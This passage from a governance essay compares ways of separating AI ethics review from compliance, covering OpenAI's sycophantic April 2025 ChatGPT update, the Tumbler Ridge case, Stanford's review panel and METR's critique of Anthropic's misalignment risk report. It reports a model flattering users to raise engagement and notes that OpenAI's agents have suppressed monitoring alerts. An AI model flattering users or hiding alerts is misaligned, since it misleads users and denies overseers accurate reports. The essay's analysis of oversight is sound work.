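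Engineers had prepared many candidate versions and tried the best of them on a small share of users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too inclined to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

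OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some expert testers reported the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. In both accounts, experienced staff had misgivings before the launch.

OpenAI had tests that could block a release, but none of them measured sycophancy. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and for the most advanced models the company also checked for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. It also tested for some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop launches. Researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had given no one a way to enforce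 that ethical judgment.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", in its words. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on staff impressions even when the numbers looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy. If OpenAI keeps this promise, the testers will have the power they lacked in April.

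According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's immediate fix was to restore a version from March that CEO Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August OpenAI released a model that was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Two months later Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

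Commercial pressure explains this episode better than legal compliance does. Neither SB 53 nor the European Code applied yet, and lawyers have no part in the decision in either account. The number of people who returned each day had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. In its defence, OpenAI says people come back to a product because it is useful. But its researchers ran a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harms people, since those who are lonely or troubled may use chatbots more, but it does make frequent use a poor sign that a product is good for someone.

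Nevertheless, a harm on the list of blocking tests could stop a launch, while any other harm had to be weighed against user numbers. No law required OpenAI to create this list, so separating ethics from legal compliance would not have fixed this weakness, which people usually blame on compliance. Model Behavior was already a separate team with good judgment, and it was right, but it could not veto a release.

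A legal requirement might have helped, but only if somebody had thought of sycophancy in time, which was possible because Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for child exploitation material, as the law required, and for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI was willing to look for some dangers without a legal requirement, but those it chose came mostly from hostile users rather than from the product.

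An earlier dispute at OpenAI ended differently. In 2020 its researchers became concerned about Replika, an AI companion app built on OpenAI's technology, because some users were becoming emotionally dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other staff argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The reporting does not establish that the researchers' objections caused the split. Even if they did, giving up one customer would have been much easier than holding back an improvement to the company's main product, so ethics staff may win mainly when the stakes for the business are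 low.

### The account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the activity and banned the account, but the company did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), a CIVICUS LENS interview with the AI policy researcher Caio Machado, reports 38 lawsuits against OpenAI in a US federal court.

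This decision concerned one user rather than a release, but it also raises the question of who can make a company act on a warning. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold at the time for referring a user to the police. The company had set that threshold itself, and Canada has no binding AI law.

Who made the decision is in dispute. The plaintiffs allege that some staff recommended contacting the police and that people above them refused. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the plaintiffs in one group of suits blame the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies the claims. The government of British Columbia sued later in September and blames Altman and other leaders. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), relaying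 a *Guardian* report, says the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Both accounts could be true if the global affairs team objected to contacting the police and Altman agreed, but they are still allegations in pending cases.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria and says it would report the same activity today. It says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and it has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Machado points out that the company could change the criteria again and that its pledge gives no independent body the power to review individual decisions. The number of referrals is also weak evidence of how many real threats the company missed or how many harmless users it reported.

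If the staff did recommend calling the police, the case looks like an example of a rule replacing judgment. People who had examined the account thought it was dangerous, and the threshold gave their superiors a reason to do nothing more. The company's policy did not require a referral for activity below the threshold, but that does not explain why making one would have been wrong.

But a high threshold can rest on an ethical judgment. Someone who writes about violence may be working on a novel or describing a fear, and a company that reports such people could send armed police to the homes of innocent users. Machado also warns of bias, since studies have found that some systems for detecting hate speech disproportionately flag African American English. An executive who insisted on the threshold might have been protecting users' privacy on principle.

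The plaintiffs suggest a worse motive, that executives put the company's image first. They also mention a separate incident in which OpenAI locked down its offices and told the San Francisco police about a threat to its own staff. Machado notes that the circumstances differed, so the comparison is less damning than it would be if the two threats were equally specific. The public evidence does not show whether the decision came from concern for privacy, fear of bad publicity or a mechanical reading of the rule.

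Knowing what the user went on to do also makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. In June 2025 the reviewers had one flagged account among an unknown number of others. A court would need to see how many similar conversations they read that month, what they recommended in each case, and what reasons they received when someone overruled them. If OpenAI kept good records, some of this may come out in the litigation.

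A legal duty to report threats would have strengthened the staff's position if the activity met the law's threshold. If it did not, executives could have cited the law instead of the company's policy to justify not reporting. A very broad duty would avoid that problem but push companies to report ambiguous conversations to protect themselves. Machado proposes legislation that sets a clear threshold and requires human review, with trained threat-assessment professionals for ambiguous cases and a direct route to the police for imminent threats. The law would then require expert judgment in the hard cases, much as a federal rule was once the reason the consulting firm had an ethics board. It would still have to specify whether an executive could overrule the experts.

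## Ways of separating the two that have been tried

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases allege that OpenAI's reviewers could recommend calling the police but could not require it. Stanford University gave its ethics reviewers more power by letting them delay funding. Most of the other arrangements that hospitals and AI companies have tried give reviewers less power than Stanford's.

### Stanford's hold on research money

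American research ethics boards are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying research among its risks, and many decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects. In 2020 Stanford created a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider harm to society. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year. Researchers applying for a grant from the university's AI institute also write a page or more on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, sends them to the panel, and releases no money until the panel has finished its review.

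The panel's members are Stanford faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two of them read each proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different perspective. They can pass it, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend that the institute not fund it. The institute makes the final decision.

One team wanted to build sensors that measure stress at work. The researchers saw that an oppressive employer could use the sensors to monitor staff, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, they explained how they would protect their own data, which did not address what might happen once somebody sold the technology. The researchers finally agreed to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although the promise would not bind a company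 that built its own version.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of those seeking small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned, which suggests that the review was more than a formality.

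Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers with small grants and received replies from 23 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37 per cent of those who had not had to respond to the panel would do so only if the institute required it. Of all respondents, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced their project's design. This figure is uncertain because there were so few replies, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent.

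Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a smaller effect on the work itself. Four named a specific change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team that had been studying well-being in buildings began to treat privacy as its main research question. Six others expected the review to influence their projects later. There was no comparison group, and a few people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so even these results may overstate its effect.

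A less prominent finding suggests that compliance can narrow judgment. Although the instructions asked about harm to society, 14 of the 35 statements raised matters that an ordinary ethics board already covers, such as participants' consent. Ten interviewees said they engaged with research ethics frequently or increasingly, but when asked what this involved, only three mentioned anything outside the board's responsibilities. They may have named the most familiar examples. But it looks as though years of compliance review had taught many researchers what counts as an ethical question, and they needed a separate process to look further.

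Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. These figures show what people discussed, but not how many projects changed.

In a later case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the panel's instructions helped them realise that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the available guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for further help. In response, the panel developed a framework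 for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Federal rules did not allow Stanford to give this work to its existing ethics board. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) respond to a proposal that such boards consider harm to whole groups. Several of them help run the Stanford review, so they have a stake in the question. They argue that the boards are already overburdened and that researchers may leave responsibility for ethics to whoever runs the compliance process. They also admit that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a lot of academics' time, and that the challenge is to grow "without devolving into a compliance function".

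A contract can make a separate review more binding without turning it into law. The European Research Council runs a similar review, and for ethically complex projects it writes the researchers' promises into the grant contract. This makes the promises easier to enforce, but it may also lead researchers to promise less, as SB 53 may lead developers to do.

Stanford's reviewers had power because researchers needed their approval to receive funding. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a review to other resources, such as permission to hire. For a frontier developer, computing power would be the obvious choice, since no large training run can start without it. A review before training would come before the company had spent most of the money, when changing the plan would still be fairly cheap. But it would be too early to catch a fault like the flattery in the April 2025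 ChatGPT update, so the company would need another review before release.

Stanford's projects are also much smaller than a developer's. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page ethics statement for about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. A professor loses little by waiting two weeks for a grant, but a developer that delays a major model may lose customers to a rival, so its reviewers would face much more pressure to finish.

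### Advice for people who ask

Most American hospitals have an ethics consultation service, which advises on difficult decisions such as whether to withdraw a ventilator. A review starts when a patient, relative or member of staff asks for one. A consultant, a small team or a committee then gathers the facts, talks to the people involved and explains which options seem justifiable. The patient, the family and the clinicians usually still make the decision.

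Outside rules helped hospital ethics committees spread. *IntegratedEthics* (Fox, Bottrell and colleagues, 2010) notes that only 1 per cent of American hospitals reported having an ethics committee in 1981, but more than 90 per cent had one by 1998. Maryland began requiring them in 1987, and in 1992 the main hospital accreditation body started to require some way of considering ethical issues in patient care, though both rules left the conclusions to the hospitals.

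There is some evidence that consultation changes decisions. Fox and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced treatment that did not benefit patients and shortened hospital stays. No one has shown as much for ethics teams at AI companies, although shorter hospital stays are much easier to measure than prevented disasters.

The main weakness is that people rarely request ethics consultations. The median American hospital handles about three case consultations a year, the same as in 2000. Fewer than a fifth of hospitals formally evaluate the service. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests among physicians, advance practice providers, and nurses* reports a survey at one academic medical centre, where the median rating of the service's effectiveness was 71 out of 100 among doctors and 61 among nurses. Those who would not call again mentioned bad experiences, consultants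 of uneven quality and advice that was not specific enough.

Some universities offer similar help to researchers. Taylor, Porter and colleagues (2022), in *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services*, heard from 49 of the 57 services they contacted in the United States and Canada. Requests had increased over ten years, but some services still received few.

An AI developer could set up a consultation service cheaply, and engineers with doubts might welcome it. But the service relies on people sensing that something is wrong, so it would not reach those without doubts, such as the director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. Consultation therefore works better as an addition to a required review than as a substitute for one.

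Hospitals differ in whether their ethics programmes also handle regulatory compliance. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 372 hospitals, reports that 29 per cent of ethics programmes include compliance, while almost all include clinical ethics. The survey does not measure whether hospitals that combine the two jobs handle new ethical problems better or worse than similar hospitals that do not, which would be valuable evidence for AI developers.

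### The Veterans Affairs experiment

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, concluded that its ethics work was too separate. Its ethics centre reports in *IntegratedEthics* (2007) that ethics committees were seldom influential, often lacked resources and focused narrowly on clinical cases. Research questions went to another board, and business questions went to compliance officers and human resources. These groups rarely shared what they knew, so nobody dealt with problems that involved more than one of them.

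But VA also warned that employees who concentrate on rules may treat "no rule" as "no problem", which is the main fear of people who want to separate the two reviews. An independent audit had also found signs that staff sometimes cared more about meeting their targets than about ethics.

VA distinguished rules-based programmes from values-based ones and connected the two. A rules-based programme aims to prevent, detect and punish violations, while a values-based one expects employees to use judgment in situations the rules don't cover. Fox and colleagues criticise traditional ethics committees for treating compliance as somebody else's responsibility. Because rules need interpretation, Fox and colleagues want people to ask how to apply them in a way that serves the organisation's purpose. Edelman's work on employers offers a similar lesson.

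The programme, which VA introduced at all 153 of its medical centres from early 2008, has three parts. Consultants advise on individual cases, "preventive ethics" teams look for the causes of repeated problems, and leaders are supposed to show that ethics matters. Suppose families and neurosurgeons at one hospital keep disagreeing about when to remove ventilators. A consultant can help with each patient, but a preventive ethics team would ask which hospital routines keep causing the conflict. An AI developer could use the same approach after a bad release by asking why the testers' doubts had so little influence.

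The US Department of Veterans Affairs kept ethics and compliance in separate offices under one senior official. Its staff page from the early 2020s, *Office of Oversight, Risk and Ethics*, lists an ethics centre, a compliance office and an internal audit office, each with its own head. The official can make the offices share what they know, but can also neglect one of them.

Most of the evidence that the programme worked comes from VA itself. Bioethics Today's *Evaluating Ethics Quality* describes four years of data showing significant improvements, based on a workbook that helps hospitals evaluate their ethics programmes against the model's own standards. These improvements may mean that hospitals became more ethical, or that they got better at meeting the standards.

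In 2014 the department's inspector general found that the VA hospital in Phoenix had left about 1,700 waiting veterans off its official waiting list, which made its delays look shorter. VA had warned about this kind of behaviour seven years earlier, and its ethics programme was already in place. Things might have been worse without the programme, but it could not overcome the pressure to meet targets. An AI developer that rewards managers for launching on time can expect the same difficulty.

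### Ethics boards and internal audit

Several technology companies have created ethics boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses the term for any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so it covers bodies with very different powers. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but these are about content on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's AETHER committee advised the company's leaders on AI. DeepMind had a review committee that played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

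Other boards have collapsed. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, because of objections to some of the members. An ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, lasted three years. It collapsed in 2022, when nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations embarrassed Axon, but those members could no longer influence what the company did.

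A board's charter determines what triggers a review and whether the company must obey the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could oversee model releases, commission outside tests, interpret the company's principles or advise its directors. It might also have the power to delay a release. They warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. If so, a part-time board that only checks other people's work would leave the company worse off.

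An ethics board could also check legal compliance, but Schuett and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of time and expertise that most members would lack. The people a company would want on the board are often poor choices for checking its records. This is a practical reason to separate the two tasks, and it applies whether or not compliance work corrupts ethical judgment.

A board could also hear from whistleblowers. Because its members would belong to the company or have a contract with it, an employee could show them sensitive material with less risk to confidentiality. At OpenAI, a trusted board might have given the three dismissed researchers somewhere to take a disagreement about what METR should know. Employees would have to believe the board was independent of the managers they were complaining about.

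Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and, in a well-designed system, report to the board of directors. Many directors work part-time and depend on managers for information, so Schuett and colleagues describe internal auditors as possible independent allies for them. Banks and other large companies often make internal audit part of a system called the three lines of defence, which Schuett has also proposed for AI developers. In this system, product teams manage the risks of their own work, specialist risk and compliance staff set and monitor standards, and internal auditors check both groups.

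The three lines model separates people by how close they are to the product, regardless of whether they review it for legal or ethical problems. Compliance staff and ethics staff would usually both belong to the second line, so a company could follow the model fully and still have one office do both jobs.

Internal auditors could check whether an ethics team has any influence by listing every objection reviewers raised to the last twenty releases, who answered it, and whether the product changed. If reviewers had objected thirty times and changed nothing, the directors would have good reason to ask why. The audit would come after the releases, though, and would miss any objection that staff had learned not to write down.

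### Two outside reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's voluntary policy provides for two kinds of outside review. One is the roughly annual check of procedure. The other is a review of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why.

METR carried out a substantive review in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

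METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is correct, Anthropic reached the right answer for reasons that will get weaker as its models improve. A reviewer who checked only procedure might have found nothing wrong, since Anthropic could have completed every step it promised and published on time.

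The review also shows why access to unpublished material matters. Anthropic gave METR examples that it left out of the published report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could criticise Anthropic publicly but could not delay a release. Its review appeared about three months after the date the risk claim applied to, by which time a frontier developer may have newer models. METR estimated only one kind of danger and did not judge whether the public should bear it. Its review would not have covered the 100 scattered deaths from a chatbot's medical advice.

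Even so, this is the clearest example of a reviewer telling a frontier developer that its conclusion may be right but its reasoning is inadequate. A regulator who wants more than paperwork could ask compliance reviewers to assess developers' reasoning in the same way. This would make compliance review more substantive without moving it into an ethics office.

### Could one team satisfy the White House accord?

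According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six developers that signed the White House accord are to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Unless the January standards require a split, one internal team could probably do everything the accord asks of the company's own staff, including running the safety tests, maintaining the controls and preparing the reports. That team could not also serve as the outside auditor or the independent board-level committee. So the accord separates the people who operate the controls from those who check them, and lets each company decide whether the internal team should also judge if a release is acceptable.

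A single team has advantages because few people understand frontier models well, and a team with commitments to the White House will find it easier to get staff and computing time. The trouble is likely to come in January, when the team faces a deadline to document its controls for the auditor and a reviewer wants two weeks to investigate harm that no control covers. Because the investigation has no deadline, the team may put it off. A company with one team could reduce this problem by exempting a few members from documentation work and letting them write directly to the board committee.

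Companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first audits may rely heavily on what each company says about itself, as Google's 2012 privacy assessment did. The accord is also voluntary, so an auditor who finds a serious problem may have no way to make the company fix it.

### If AI does the compliance checks

Much compliance work consists of comparing documents with rules, which AI can increasingly do. If lack of time is what keeps reviewers from thinking about unfamiliar risks, automation could achieve much of what separation is meant to.

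Using AI for compliance work leaves more time for ethical judgment only if the company keeps enough of its reviewers. Suppose five reviewers work a total of 200 hours a week, with 150 hours on compliance and 50 on everything else, and an AI system cuts the compliance work to 30 hours. If the company keeps all five, they have 170 hours for judgment. Two reviewers would have 50 hours, the same as before, and one would have ten. A manager who sees reviewers mainly as a cost of obeying the law will be inclined to keep only one or two.

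Research ethics boards went through a similar change when professional staff took over from faculty volunteers. After that, an unusual problem reached the faculty only if an administrator noticed it. An AI system that sorts files into routine and difficult would also determine which problems people see. To catch difficult files that the system missed, a developer could send a random sample of the "routine" ones to human reviewers without telling them how the system had classified the files.

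People also discover things while doing dull work. The monitor who noticed odd signatures at the Chicago HIV practice was checking forms. AI can compare every signature in every file, so it might have found them sooner, but only if somebody had asked it to look for forgery or it was good at noticing things nobody had asked about.

A developer that uses its own models to check its compliance also cannot assume they will report every violation, since OpenAI's agents have proved able to suppress monitoring alerts. The developer would need to test the checker without relying on a similar model, for example by planting known violations and counting how many it reports.

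Some paperwork is useful mainly because a person has to write it. One Stanford researcher said the prospect of the panel's review made the team spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology. AI could produce a similar page in seconds, perhaps with a better list of dangers, but the team might learn nothing from it. Other researchers had found it hard to start from a blank page and wanted more examples and prompts, which AI could provide after they had written a first draft.

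Automating a check makes sense when the company needs only the answer, such as whether a report has all its required sections or went out within 30 days, but less sense when the check is meant to get the people building a model to think about what the model might do. A combined compliance and ethics form contains both kinds of question, so a company that automates the whole form could lose that thinking without noticing.

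### The designs compared

Stanford's review comes closest to combining a wide scope with the power to delay projects, but the evidence on it comes from small university grants. The outside reviews of AI developers have much less power, though they deal with much larger risks.

| Design | Scope | Independence | Power to delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Harm to society from research | Faculty from other departments; the funder has the final say | Strong, because the money waits | First-year survey and interviews, with no comparison group |
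| Hospital ethics consultation | Mostly individual clinical decisions | Usually hospital staff | Little, since it advises on request | Some studies of changed treatment; low use |
| VA's integrated programme | Clinical, research, business and workplace ethics | Separate offices under one official | Mainly advisory | Improvement by its own standards, but a major scandal in 2014 |
| AI company ethics board | Whatever the charter says | Varies from staff committees to outsiders | Usually weak, unless decisions are binding | A few cases, including two prominent failures |
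| Internal audit | Whether controls and reviews work | Employees who report to the directors | Indirect, through the directors | Common elsewhere; little evidence from frontier AI |
| Anthropic's outside procedural review | Whether the company followed its policy | Outside reviewer | None of its own | Cannot show whether the conclusions were right |
| METR's review of Anthropic | One type of catastrophic risk | Outside organisation that needs the company's cooperation | None of its own | One detailed review that found weak reasoning |
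| White House accord | Internal safety controls | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | Unclear before the standards appear | None yet |
| Automated compliance checks | Rules that a system can test | Depends on who builds and tests the system | Only if the company makes a pass compulsory | Mostly inference from earlier changes in staffing |
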